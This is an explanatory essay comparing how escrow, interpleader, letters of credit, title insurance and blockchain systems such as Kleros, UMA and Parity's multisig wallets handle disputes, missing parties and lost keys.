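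Someone with ordinary authority might have sent the buyer the $19,000 and kept the rest until the sellers replied. The escrow company could not, because only one side had made a proposal and the company could not treat the sellers' silence as consent. A court, however, can rule by default against a person who ignores a lawsuit, and by November the company had requested a default against both sellers.

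### Interpleader, step by step

The company's lawsuit was an interpleader. The procedure dates from the fourteenth century, when it protected defendants from having to pay the same debt twice, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Wells Fargo Bank v. Mesh Suture* (2022), a ruling by a US federal appeals court. It usually runs as follows:

1. The holder files a complaint that names the rival claimants and states that it does not want the money for itself.
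2. It pays the money into the court's registry, an account under the court's control. Under the federal statute it can post a bond instead.
3. The judge decides whether the case is suitable. The rival claims must be genuine, because someone who owed money could otherwise invent a second claimant to avoid paying the first.
4. The judge releases the holder from liability and lets it leave the case.
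5. The claimants argue against each other, and the court pays the winner.

If the buyer and seller both live in California, the holder would normally bring an interpleader case in state court. A holder can also reach federal court in two ways. The first is a statute, 28 U.S.C. 1335 (govinfo, *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*), that requires at least $500 in dispute, rival claimants who are citizens of different states, and a deposit or bond. The second is Rule 22 (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*), which also lets a holder use interpleader after being sued. Rule 22 covers a holder that denies owing some or all of the money, so a title insurer could use it while contesting a claim.

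Rule 22 does not require the holder to deposit the money with the court, but it does not by itself give a federal court power to hear the case. According to *Navigating The Interpleader Process* (Austin, 2023), the case must either involve a question of federal law or have more than $75,000 in dispute and a holder from a different state than every claimant. If the buyer lived in Nevada and the seller in California, the dispute over the $10,000 deposit would qualify under the statute but not under the rule.

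The claimants often pay the holder's legal costs as well as their own. Justia's *2007 California Code of Civil Procedure Chapter 6. Interpleader* (2007) allows the judge to take the holder's costs and reasonable legal fees out of the deposit and decide at the end whether one of the claimants should pay them. If the holder's lawyer cost $3,000, the winner of the roof dispute would receive $7,000 unless the judge made the loser cover the fee.

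Federal courts follow a similar practice. In *Transamerica Premier Ins. Co. v. Growney*, a federal appeals court said that reimbursing the holder's fees is common but left the decision to the trial judge's discretion, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah has taken the same approach. According to a ruling published by FindLaw, a holder usually gets nothing if it acted in bad faith or stands to benefit from the lawsuit. *Interpleading Cross-Complainant Likely Not a Neutral Stakeholder Given Competing Claims* reports on a 2021 California case in which a holder had the use of $5.5 million for four years while others disputed who owned it. The court did not accept that the holder was neutral and refused its fees.

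Waiting for a court can be expensive when somebody needs the money. In August 2019 the chair of Mesh Suture, a medical start-up, tried to dismiss its chief executive, who was the only person authorised to sign for the company's bank account. The chief executive moved the entire $3.9 million balance elsewhere and returned it three days later. When Wells Fargo learned of the dispute, it restricted everyone's access but allowed seven payments, totalling over $460,000, that both men approved. In November it filed an interpleader over the remaining $3.36 million.

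The chair alleged that someone had mismanaged or diverted the company's money and that more could be lost. In February 2020 the court therefore appointed a receiver, an officer of the court, to run the account. When Wells Fargo asked in April to deposit the money in the court's registry, the judge refused because that would have made it hard for the company to function. By July 2021, when the case ended in the trial court, the receiver had controlled the account for 17 months and $1.15 million remained. His and his lawyer's fees account for only part of the difference, because he was also paying the company's essential bills. The judge never had to decide which man was right about the dismissal, because the chief executive had told the court that he had no interest in the account, hoping to end the case by leaving only one claimant. The court held him to that statement and gave his opponent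 control of the money, and the Tenth Circuit agreed.

In an ordinary interpleader, the holder's main choice is when to stop waiting and file. This narrow discretion works because courts already exist, can compel people to answer, and can enforce their decisions. An escrow company doesn't have to judge a dispute over a roof, for example, because a court must.

### Letters of credit

Banks have an older and stricter way of settling trades between people who do not trust each other, called a letter of credit. It is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents. In the usual explanation, a clothing manufacturer in Taiwan would use one when selling to a buyer in the United States because it fears that the buyer will refuse to pay after the goods have shipped, and it would not want to sue in a foreign court. Mann (2000) sets out this explanation in *The Role of Letters of Credit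 in Payment Transactions* and then questions it.

The buyer asks its bank to issue a letter of credit, which lists the documents the seller must present. These typically include an invoice, a packing list, an insurance certificate and a transport document showing that the seller has shipped the goods. The seller ships the goods, collects the documents and presents them. If they match the letter's terms, the bank must pay, even if the buyer complains about the goods, because its promise is independent of the sale. If they do not match, the bank owes nothing unless the buyer agrees to overlook the problem, which is called a waiver. The banks' fees come to about a quarter of one percent, or $2,500 on a sale of $1 million.

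Under international rules in force in the 1990s, a bank had to ignore any condition in a letter of credit that did not name a document to prove it, according to *Examination of Documents Waiver of Discrepancies and Notice* from the International Chamber of Commerce, which publishes the rules. For example, a bank would have ignored a condition that said only "the clothes must be well made," because it had no document to check. A smart contract also needs its conditions in a form it can check, but if one of them depends on an oracle that never reports, the program stops instead of ignoring the condition.

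In the summer of 1999, the law professor Ronald Mann collected data on 500 letter-of-credit transactions, 100 from each of five banks in the United States. The bank's client was the buyer in half of them and the seller in the other half. According to the banks' own records, the papers presented conformed to the letter of credit in only 27 percent of the transactions. The bank could have refused to pay in the other 365 or so, but in all but one of those the buyer waived the problems and paid in full.

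The study covered only five banks, and banks may be too quick to record a mismatch, but the low rate of conformity does not seem unusual. Bergami reports an International Chamber of Commerce estimate that 60 to 70 percent of presentations worldwide contain discrepancies.

The result is odd because sellers seem to pay for a guarantee and then lose the right to it by making mistakes in the paperwork. Mann argued that the letter's main attraction is the information it conveys, rather than the guarantee. A bank knows its customers, so its willingness to issue a letter assures a distant seller that the buyer is unlikely to withhold payment without good reason. The letter can also assure a government that the trade is genuine and not a way to launder money.

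Three other law professors replied to him. Gillette (2000), in *Letters of Credit as Signals*, objected that once a bank has promised to pay, the seller has little reason to care about the buyer's reliability. He also noted that few of the discrepancies concerned the goods, with incorrect shipments making up 4 percent and partial shipments 2 percent. A buyer who expects the right clothes gains little by rejecting them over a late form, but may still value the right to refuse if a seller cheats. Gillette added that a bank has a reason to record doubtful papers as faulty. The buyer can easily overrule that finding, but a buyer who did not want to pay would be angry if the bank had been lenient.

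Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, asked why anyone would buy a letter of credit as a signal when a bank could write a cheap letter of reference. He thought Mann had overlooked the buyer's risk of paying for goods that are defective or never sent. Payment in advance protects only the seller and payment after delivery protects only the buyer, while a letter of credit gives each some protection.

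*Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence* (Corré, 2000) explains why a seller may not check its papers closely against the letter of credit. The employee who assembles the papers probably had no part in agreeing the letter and would need time to find out exactly what it requires. The seller can save that effort because the buyer will usually waive mistakes in the papers. Refusing them would not cancel the debt, since the buyer would still owe the price under the contract of sale. A buyer who means to pay therefore has little reason to refuse, and one who does not must weigh the saving against a lawsuit and a damaged reputation. For example, if clothes worth $1 million fell in value to $900,000 at sea, a buyer who expected refusal to cost $150,000 would still waive the mistake.

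Gillette and Corré seem to have the better explanation of the waivers, because a right can be useful even if people rarely exercise it. Mann's figures cannot settle the matter, since they come only from trades in which the parties had chosen a letter of credit. They do show that most payments under the strict rules depended on a waiver, usually by the buyer. A program that paid only on matching documents would have blocked about 365 of the 500 payments. Its developers could easily let the buyer approve a blocked payment, but the seller would then depend on the buyer again.

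### Two keys out of three

Courts and waivers help little when the parties are anonymous and one of them refuses to concede. OpenBazaar, an online marketplace that opened in 2016, held bitcoin payments in the two-of-three multisig described earlier, with an outsider called a moderator holding the third key. Either the buyer or the seller could open a dispute. The moderator then read their messages, looked at any photographs and proposed how to divide the money. The division took effect once the buyer or seller also signed it.

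Unlike an escrow holder, the moderator decides who is right. In the roof dispute, he could award the buyer $4,000 of the deposit and the seller $6,000. But he cannot move the money alone, because he holds only one of the three keys and two are needed. He could steal it only by conspiring with the buyer or the seller.

The harder problem was that moderators might favor sellers. Anyone could offer to moderate and set a fee, payable only if there was a dispute. Sellers listed the moderators they accepted, and the buyer picked one from the list. Fewer sellers might therefore list a moderator who often sided with buyers, while each buyer might never deal with him again. There was no higher moderator to appeal to. A buyer could in principle sue, but would first have to find out who the seller and the moderator were.

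OpenBazaar also had to deal with people who stopped answering. Later versions of the software set a time limit, 45 days by default, after which the seller could take the money without the buyer's approval if the buyer had neither released it nor complained. Under a rule like this, the result for the sellers in South San Francisco who ignored two letters could have been very different, depending on which side the programmers favoured. The company that developed OpenBazaar ended its support in 2021, when it ran short of money.

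### Juries with money at stake

With one moderator, the outcome depends on that person's honesty. Kleros, which Howell and Potgieter examined, launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018 and replaces the moderator with a jury. People who want to serve stake (lock up) tokens in a "court" for a particular kind of dispute. Suppose the house deposit is in a smart contract that names Kleros as its arbitrator. When the buyer complains, both sides upload evidence and the program draws jurors at random, often three to begin with. People who stake more tokens are more likely to be drawn, and the same person can be drawn more than once. The jurors choose between rulings defined in the contract, such as "refund the buyer" and "pay the seller", and the contract carries out the majority's choice.

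In Kleros, jurors who vote with the majority share the fees, plus part of the stakes of jurors who do not. Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with one another because it has no independent record of the truth to check their votes against. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever seems most obvious. If each juror expects the others to vote honestly, honest voting pays best. For the same reason, if a juror who knows a lot about roofs correctly expects two jurors who know nothing about them to choose the wrong answer, voting with them pays better than voting for the right one.

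The loser can appeal by paying for a jury with twice as many jurors plus one, so three become seven and then 15. Suppose a group owns 30 percent of the stake and always votes for the seller. Its chance of winning a majority is about 22 percent with three jurors, 13 percent with seven, and 5 percent with 15. If the group owned 60 percent of the stake, appeals would instead increase its chance of a majority, from 65 percent with three jurors to 79 percent with 15.

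Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described in 2015 how a seller could bribe jurors without paying them anything. Suppose a juror gains $10 by voting with the majority and loses $10 otherwise. The seller promises $21 to any juror who votes for the seller when the majority votes for the buyer. A juror who votes for the seller then gets $10 if the majority does too and $11 if it doesn't. A juror who votes for the buyer gets $10 at best and loses $10 at worst. Every juror does better by voting for the seller whatever the others do, so the seller wins unanimously and owes nobody anything. The jurors have to believe the promise, which is harder to arrange as the jury grows, and some will refuse bribes on principle, though the design gives them no financial reason to.

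Kleros can divide money that a smart contract holds, but it cannot evict a tenant or record a deed. In a Mexican rental dispute, an arbitrator put the question to a Kleros jury and wrote the jury's answer into an ordinary arbitration award, which a court then enforced. The result took effect outside the blockchain through the courts, which the blockchain was supposed to replace.

### Votes on what happened

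UMA asks a larger group to vote, but only when somebody objects. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. In early 2025, anyone could propose an outcome by putting down a $750 bond. If nobody challenged it within two hours, the program paid the winners. A challenger also had to put down a bond. The first challenge normally led to a new proposal, and a second challenge sent the question to the holders of UMA's token. They voted secretly and then revealed their votes, which took about two days. Holders with more tokens had more votes, and anyone who voted with the minority lost a small part of their stake.

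Most markets never reach a vote, because the result of an election or a football match is usually clear. Two markets that did in 2025 show how voting can go wrong.

Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. On 25 March UMA's voters settled the market as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Users who examined the blockchain records reported that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. A holder with that share needs just over a third of the remaining votes for a majority. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but refused refunds because, it said, the market had not malfunctioned.

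Many traders called the vote an attack. Others who followed UMA replied that its largest holders voted in every dispute and had chosen the answer they expected to win, to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. If they were right, the result didn't require dishonesty, because once a few large holders favor one answer, the penalty gives everyone else a reason to follow.

The other market asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June he appeared at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket and matching trousers. Some news organisations called it a suit, and others did not. Polymarket's rules required a consensus of credible reporting, and the company posted a note saying it saw none. After repeated challenges, UMA's voters settled the market as "no" in July. By then traders had exchanged more than $200 million of shares. That figure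 counts a share every time it changes hands, so the winners and losers had much less at stake, though still a large sum.

Everyone could see the photographs, so a better source of facts would not have helped. The voters had to interpret "suit", as a moderator in the house sale would have to interpret "repair". A judge would have the same difficulty, but would have to explain the decision and could not have a financial stake in it. UMA's program did not stop token holders from betting on a market and then voting on its result, and because accounts are anonymous, outsiders could not easily tell who had done so. The California court refused fees to a third party that held the money but was not clearly neutral, and UMA's rules had no equivalent test.

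Security also depended on the price of the tokens, because an attacker would not want to buy a majority of the votes if that cost more than the attack could earn. In mid-2025 all the UMA tokens in circulation were worth roughly $100 million, and voters staked only some of them. Buying control would push up the price, and a visible fraud would probably destroy the value of the attacker's tokens. But someone who already owned many tokens could influence the answer to a single ambiguous question without buying more, and could easily defend that answer as honest.

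In August 2025 UMA's token holders approved a change that limited who could propose outcomes for Polymarket. The first approved list had 37 addresses, belonging to employees of the companies involved and to users with good records. Anyone could still challenge a proposal, and the token holders still had the final vote. The change reduced careless proposals but would not have prevented either vote, because both disputes were about what the answer should be. The following month Polymarket began using automatic price data to settle markets on digital currency prices, which need no interpretation.

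### Who makes the choice

All of these arrangements leave disputes to people. Escrow and letters of credit do so openly, through a judge or the buyer. The blockchain systems automate the payment but rely on recruited strangers to decide where it should go. Replacing an escrow company with a program therefore changes who decides and what they can gain or lose.

| | What people decide | Who they are | What they can gain or lose |
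|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow and interpleader | Who is entitled to the deposit | A judge | Nothing from the result |
| Letter of credit | Whether to overlook faulty papers | The buyer | The price of the goods, the buyer's reputation and future trade |
| OpenBazaar | How to divide the payment | A moderator picked from the seller's list | A fee, and future work from sellers |
| Kleros | Which ruling to apply | Randomly drawn token holders | Fees and part of their stake, depending on the majority |
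| UMA | What happened, and what the question meant | Any token holders who vote | Rewards, part of their stake and any bets they have made |

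## Missing parties: dead sellers, vanished lenders and lost keys

A dispute has at least two people who could end it by signing something, but nobody can sign to remove the 1988 mortgage on the $400,000 house, because only the lender's signature would do that and the lender no longer exists.

### A mortgage that nobody can release

A mortgage stays on the county records until someone records a release, even if the borrower repaid the loan decades earlier. If the title insurer won't overlook a $20,000 loan from 1988, for example, the seller can use the procedure in *Section 2941.7* of the California Civil Code (2024) for owners who have repaid a loan and cannot find the lender.

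Most Californian home loans use a deed of trust, which gives a neutral trustee the power to sell the house if the borrower stops paying. The trustee gives up that power by recording a release when the lender asks for one. If no lender is there to ask, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The owner searches for the lender. This means writing to every known address, checking the telephone directory for the lender's last known city, checking the Secretary of State's records if the lender was a company, and asking the regulator if it was a bank.
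2. The owner buys a bond, normally for twice the original loan, which would be $40,000 here. If the lender reappears and proves that the debt was still owing, the bond company pays.
3. The owner sends notice by certified mail to the lender's last address. The owner then records the bond with the county, along with a declaration under penalty of perjury that the loan is repaid and the lender is missing.
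4. The trustee waits 30 days. If the lender has not objected in writing, the trustee records the release.

If the trustee cannot be found either, a title insurance company can agree to take its place, provided the bond lasts at least five years. A lender who turns up later no longer has a claim on the house and can sue only the owner, the person who swore the declaration, or the bond company.

These steps are almost like a smart contract, with conditions, a timer and an automatic result, but they still require judgment because the bond must be "acceptable to the trustee". In *Carter v. Continental Land Title Co* (1991), a California Court of Appeal case, a borrower named William Crowder swore falsely that he had repaid a $30,000 loan and that the lender had disappeared. The title company acting as trustee accepted a bond that expired 60 days after the release. By the time Charley Carter acquired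 the loan from the supposedly missing lender, the bond had lapsed and Crowder was apparently bankrupt. The company argued that the statute had left it no choice, but the court held it liable because 60 days was too short for a lender to discover the release and make a claim.

Sometimes the lender still exists but neglects the paperwork after a payoff. Title insurers in several states can then record the release themselves. In California, a title company may do so 75 days after the payoff (California Civil Code, *Section 2941*, 2011), but it must first give the lender and the trustee 10 days' written notice (California Court of Appeal, *Trustors Security Service v. Title Recon Tracking Service*, 1996). In New Mexico, the insurer must wait 90 days and mail notice to the lender's last known address at least 10 days before recording (New Mexico Statutes, *Alternative form of release of mortgage;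 filing by title insurer*, 2014).

Minnesota Statutes' *Title Insurance Company; Mortgage Release Certificate* has no notice step. Instead, it covers only mortgages of $1.5 million or less, requires that the loan was paid according to the lender's payoff statement, and makes the insurer pay for the lender's losses if the release was a mistake. This process would work well for the seller's current $150,000 mortgage, which the escrow holder pays off at closing. It would not help with the 1988 loan unless somebody had kept the payoff statement.

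### Absent owners and unclaimed money

A bond can stand in for a debt because a debt is a sum of money, but it does not help when ownership of the land is in doubt. A previous owner's brother might have inherited a share of the house in 1975, moved abroad and never been heard from again. The present owner can then bring a quiet-title suit, which asks a court for a ruling on who owns the property that binds everyone with a possible claim, including people whose names nobody knows.

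The brother has to receive notice, but if nobody can find him, the court can let the owner publish it in a newspaper. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court required a method that someone who really wanted to reach the person might choose, so a letter must go to anyone with a known address. The Court accepted newspaper notices for people whom a reasonable search could not find, though it admitted that they would see one only by luck. Otherwise, a single untraceable person could block a settlement forever. In California, the owner must satisfy a judge that the search was diligent before publishing. Even if nobody answers, the judge must hear evidence that the owner's title is good before ruling, and cannot grant a default judgment as in an ordinary unanswered lawsuit.

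Unclaimed money is simpler to handle. If the house sale fell through and the buyer never collected the $10,000 deposit, the escrow company could not keep it. Unclaimed-property laws in American states require a holder to try to contact the owner and, after a set period, hand the money to the state. In California the period is generally three years, and the owner or the owner's heirs can claim the money from the State Controller at any time afterwards. The missing-lender procedure relies on the same law. A seller who still owed $3,000 on the 1988 mortgage could pay it to the bond company, which would hand it to the state if nobody claimed it for three years. The bond company would then owe the lender nothing. The version of the statute that the Carter court quoted in 1991 set the period at seven years.

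### A seller who dies before closing

If the seller dies a week before closing, the contract normally still binds the estate, but someone else has to sign the deed. A probate court appoints a representative, usually the executor named in the will, and in California the buyer can ask the court to order the representative to complete the sale. The process may take months, and the buyer's mortgage offer may expire first. If the seller had already placed a signed deed in escrow, courts generally treat it as delivered on the day the seller deposited it, so the escrow holder can complete the sale.

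An ordinary agent has less freedom. Section 3.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, provides that a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority, but only once the agent has notice of it. Actual authority is the power to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Suppose the seller had authorised his sister to sign the deed, then died on Monday, and she heard of his death on Wednesday. Her signature would count if she had signed on Tuesday. By Thursday she would no longer have actual authority, although a buyer who reasonably believed that she did might still be able to hold the estate to the deed.

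The rule used to be harsher. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, the court treated an act by a dead man's agent as void even though the person dealing with the agent had no notice of the death. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the second Restatement also ended the agent's authority without notice, subject to some exceptions. Under that rule, the sister's signature on Tuesday would have been worthless, and a careful buyer would have wanted proof that the seller was alive when the sister signed. States have also changed the rule by statute. The Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice* protects anyone who acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney (one written to survive the principal's incapacity) without actually knowing that the principal has died.

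The escrow holder can carry on after the seller's death because the seller could not have cancelled the escrow alone while alive. By similar reasoning, the Restatement provides that a power granted as security for a duty survives the grantor's death if the duty does.

All of these rules depend on what somebody knew and when. A smart contract has no equivalent of notice, so a program holding a seller's token would complete the sale on schedule even if the seller had died. An AI agent could read an email about the death, but if its principal stopped replying, it would have to decide whether the silence counted as notice.

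### When the absent owner seems to turn up

A fraudster can exploit any procedure for replacing an absent person by pretending that the person is absent, as Crowder did, or by impersonating them. The FBI's public warning *Protect Your Property from Illegal Sales Through Parcel Owner Impersonation* (June 2026) describes how impostors sell vacant land. They find the owner's details in public records or buy stolen data, then forge a driving licence or passport. They contact an estate agent and a title company by email or internet telephone, refuse to meet, and press for a quick sale below market price. The money goes to an accomplice, in some cases a lawyer in another state.

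The ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 245 title insurance professionals that spring and found that 59 percent of firms had seen at least one attempt in the previous calendar year, up from 28 percent in the ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study Report* (2024). The share that had seen one in the previous month rose from 19 to 45 percent. The 2024 survey had 783 responses, so a change in who answered may explain some of the rise, though probably not all of it. A quarter of the firms that had seen an attempt also reported a paid claim, or roughly 15 percent of all firms surveyed. Half of those that disclosed their average cost put it above $100,000. Vacant land was the most common target, and criminals also looked for property whose owner had recently died.

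Nobody seems to have a reliable national total for the losses. Inman (2026) reported that the FBI received 12,368 complaints about real estate fraud in 2025, with losses of more than $275 million, but those figures also include rental and timeshare fraud.

The FBI advises buyers to send a certified letter to the owner's address in the land tax records. The missing-lender procedure requires nearly the same step. A letter to the last known address gives a real owner a chance to object and delays an honest seller by only a few days.

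If the fraud succeeds anyway, an American court will normally treat the forged deed as void. The true owner keeps the land, and the buyer has to recover the price from the impostor or a title insurer. On a blockchain, a transfer signed with a stolen key is as valid as one signed by the owner, so it remains in effect.

### How 587 wallets froze in an afternoon

A transaction run by code can also have a missing party, and in the best-known case that party was a piece of code. Parity Technologies, founded by Ethereum co-creator Gavin Wood, offered a multisig wallet that was popular with start-ups. Each wallet was a smart contract with little code, which saved on fees. It forwarded most instructions to a single shared program, called a library, whose address was written permanently into the wallet.

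In July 2017 a thief exploited a flaw in an earlier version and stole about 150,000 ether, Ethereum's currency. Parity released a corrected library on 20 July, and what followed came from that correction:

1. The library was itself built like a wallet, with a function that set its owner. Parity did not run that function, so the library had no owner, as Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* explains. The wallets worked normally. In August a contributor recommended running the function when the library was released, but Parity treated this as a convenience and put it off, according to the company's own report on the freeze.
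2. On 6 November a user called devops199 ran the function and became the library's owner.
3. At 3:25 pm UTC devops199 ran another function, named "kill", which only the owner could use. It deleted the library.
4. At 3:54 pm devops199 reported the deletion on Parity's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and wrote, "I accidentally killed it."
5. Parity published a warning at 7:51 pm, according to the timeline in *Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017).

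The wallets now forwarded their instructions to an address that held no program. Sophos, a security company, quotes Parity's count of 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth about $170 million at that week's price. More than half of the ether belonged to Polkadot, another of Wood's projects, which had $98 million frozen according to O'Leary (2017).

The owners still had all their keys, knew who they were and agreed on what they wanted. In the house sale, that would be enough to release the money from escrow, because the buyer and seller can jointly instruct the holder to do almost anything. Here the owners had nobody to instruct. If an escrow company closes, a regulator or court can appoint someone to take over its accounts, but no authority could replace the library.

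### The proposal to bring the library back

The one remaining route was a hard fork, in which the people who run Ethereum's computers agree to change its rules, including the contents of an address. They had done this in 2016 to reverse a large theft, and a minority who objected kept the old version running as a separate currency. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, a Parity employee, proposed a much smaller change in *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (5chdn, 2018), written under his username. The change would bring the library back in a corrected form that nobody could claim or destroy. The request became Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999, or EIP-999.

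Supporters argued that the case was unusually clear. Nick Johnson, an Ethereum developer, set out three tests for helping people recover money: the cost should be low relative to the sum, the owner should be unambiguous, and the funds should be definitively locked. He thought Parity's wallets met all three, according to CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*. A participant in the forum discussion of *EIP-999* added that the repair would not move any ether. The wallets would start working again, and each owner's keys would control the same money as before.

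One opponent in the *EIP-999* discussion asked who would choose which mistakes to reverse, since many people had lost ether through their own errors. The opponent argued that anyone with that power would be worth bribing, and that Parity and Polkadot had a great deal to gain. Another wrote that the rescue would take value from everyone else who held ether, damage Ethereum's reputation, and let a special minority decide which transactions were valid. This opponent added that people who wanted reversible transactions could choose a program that offered them.

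The complaint about value is the weakest of these, because unfreezing 513,774 ether, out of roughly 99 million at the time, would have increased the usable supply by about half a percent. The objection about choosing winners is stronger. California's release procedure existed before any particular lender vanished, and it is open to every borrower. EIP-999 was a request for one group of owners, written by an employee of the company whose mistake had caused the loss. An earlier proposal, EIP-867, would have set up a standard process for such requests, but it also met strong opposition.

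Participants in the *EIP-999* discussion also looked for remedies that did not need a fork. One of them, who had worked on EIP-867, could find only two, insurance paid after the event and tokens representing the losses. He doubted that any investor would fund an insurer that started with enormous liabilities for past losses. A title insurer, by contrast, can take responsibility for a wrongful release because it collects premiums on many houses and few releases go wrong.

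Parity had promised to respect the community's wishes. In an April 2018 poll that counted each ether as one vote, about 55 percent of the votes were against the proposal, EIP-999, and 39 percent were in favour, with the rest indifferent. The frozen wallets could not sign anything, so their ether presumably was not counted. The poll was not binding, but Ethereum's developers never adopted the proposal.

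### Counting lost keys

Individuals lose access in more ordinary ways, such as throwing away a computer, forgetting a password or dying without telling anyone where the key is. Nobody can count these losses directly, because coins whose key is lost look the same as coins whose owner has chosen not to move them. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, estimated that between 2.78 and 3.79 million bitcoin were lost (Roberts and Rapp, 2017, *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says*), and in 2020 it put the figure at 3.7 million.

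River, a bitcoin financial company, has since estimated that 1.6 million bitcoin are lost by assigning each group of wallets a probability of loss that rises the longer they have been idle, according to CryptoRank's *River study suggests over $1.5 billion in Bitcoin lost to self-custody*. With about 20 million bitcoin in existence in 2026, River's figure is about 8 percent of the total and Chainalysis's is about 18 percent. Some of the difference may come from how the two companies treated the roughly 1.1 million coins linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's anonymous inventor, which have never moved.

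River's lower figure seems more plausible, because long-dormant coins sometimes move. On 4 July 2026 someone transferred $1.88 million from an address that had sent nothing since August 2011, according to PYMNTS's *Dormant Bitcoin Address Reawakens During Crypto Lawsuit* (2026).

The lawsuit in that title is an attempt to apply the law of missing owners to bitcoin. In March 2026 a plaintiff calling himself Noah Doe asked a New York court to declare that he and two companies owned a set of dormant addresses. The list grew to 39,069 addresses, which held 3.8 million bitcoin worth about $293 billion in late May, including coins linked to Satoshi. Doe relied on a New York law that lets a finder keep lost property worth less than $10 after a year if a reasonable effort to find the owner fails. He gave the police USB drives that listed the addresses. His unnamed expert valued each address at under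 $10, on the theory that the coins might be unrecoverable. Galaxy Research (2026) calculated that the median address held 50 bitcoin, or about $3.9 million.

The notice was a modern version of the newspaper advertisement. With a judge's permission, Doe's side sent each address a payment worth about four cents, with a link to the court papers. Galaxy Research found that all 39,069 payments arrived but doubted that many owners saw them, since most bitcoin software hides such messages and tiny payments usually come from spammers. The plaintiffs had already removed about 424 addresses whose owners reacted to earlier notices by moving coins. One address still on the list holds nearly 80,000 bitcoin stolen from the Mt. Gox exchange, so one of the absent defendants is a criminal, as in the Kelp case of 2026. The list also includes an address that never had a key.

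Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that not using something does not show an intention to give it up. It also doubts that a stranger's message can oblige an owner to answer. After a lawyer with no stake in the case asked to oppose the claim, the judge paused the case until 14 July. EconoTimes' *New York Lawsuit Lists Bitcoin (BTC) Address That Sent 75 BTC* (2026) reported in November that the coins at another address on the list had moved, and mentioned no ruling.

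Even a complete victory in court would not give Doe any of the keys. If the coins ever appeared at an exchange, he could show it the judgment and perhaps persuade it to freeze them. A quiet-title judgment on a house is more useful because the county records it, lenders rely on it and a sheriff will enforce it. If the house sale's smart contract had sent $20,000 to a vanished lender's address, the money would likewise have stayed there, whatever a court later decided.

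### Naming a substitute in advance

The law can appoint an executor, a substitute trustee or a state treasurer after someone dies or disappears, but code can pass control only to someone whose key or role the owner has already written into it. The two-of-three multisig for the house would still work after the seller's death, because the buyer and the neutral outsider could sign together. If the outsider's key were also lost, the money would be stuck.

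Vitalik Buterin has promoted a version for individuals called social recovery. The owner uses one key for everyday payments and names several guardians, who might be relatives, friends or companies. If the key disappears, a majority of guardians can approve a new one. Many wallets then delay the change by a day or two, a short equivalent of notice and waiting, so that the owner can cancel it.

If each of five guardians has a one in ten chance of losing their key over the years, the chance that three or more lose theirs, making recovery impossible, is just under 1 percent. This assumes the losses are independent, which they would not be if all five were relatives using the same app or living in the same house. Guardians can also conspire, or be tricked over the phone into approving a new key for an impostor. Title companies face the same deception, but checking identities is part of their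 regular work.

The program that counts the guardians' votes can also have flaws. In 2020 the security company OpenZeppelin found one in Argent, a wallet with social recovery, that affected some users who had not named any guardians. Recovery required approval from half of a user's guardians, so a user with no guardians needed no approvals, and a stranger could have started a recovery. Argent fixed the flaw before anyone used it to steal.

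The other common remedy is a timer. A bitcoin owner can lock coins so that an heir's key starts to work if the coins have not moved for a set period. When the period is measured in blocks, the batches in which bitcoin records transactions, the maximum is 65,535 blocks, or about 15 months. The owner must therefore move the coins at least that often to restart the timer. A thief who steals the heir's key can take the coins once the timer runs out, and an heir who loses the key gets nothing.

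The timer can also run out while the owner is alive but ill or in prison. California faces the same uncertainty about people who disappear. It presumes that they are dead after five years without word despite a diligent search, and a court can then distribute the estate. But a missing person who returns can reclaim what the heirs received, as far as that is fair, for up to five years. A bitcoin owner who leaves hospital after 16 months may find that the heir has already moved the coins, and the blockchain has no procedure for returning them.

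## Unforeseen states: title defects, market crashes and faulty code

If a house burns down before closing, the escrow holder has to go back to its principals for new instructions, even though nobody is missing and there may be no dispute. The title insurer owes nothing, because neither a fire nor a leaking roof changes who owns the house. Title insurers do cover unexpected problems with ownership, and have done so for well over a century.

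### Exclude, cure or insure over

An underwriter decides which risks an insurer will accept. When the title search on the $400,000 house turns up the $20,000 mortgage from 1988, she has no instruction for handling it. She can exclude the mortgage from the policy, demand that the seller clear it, or insure the house despite it.

To exclude the 1988 mortgage, she names it in Schedule B, the policy's list of exceptions. The insurer then owes nothing if somebody turns up holding the old loan. The new lender would probably refuse to go ahead on those terms, since the old mortgage would normally take priority over the new one. If she demands a cure, the seller has to go through the missing-lender procedure, with its $40,000 bond and 30-day wait.

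Insuring the house despite a known defect is called "insuring over" the defect, or affirmative coverage. The underwriter accepts the risk of loss from that defect, and the insurer adds wording about it to the policy, according to RISMedia's *4 Things to Know About Affirmative Coverage*. With invented figures, the underwriter might reason that a 38-year-old mortgage on which nobody has asked for a payment in decades has a one in 500 chance of leading to a valid claim. If a claim would cost $60,000 with interest and lawyers, insuring over the mortgage costs the insurer $120 on average. A month's delay could cause the buyer to lose the new loan.

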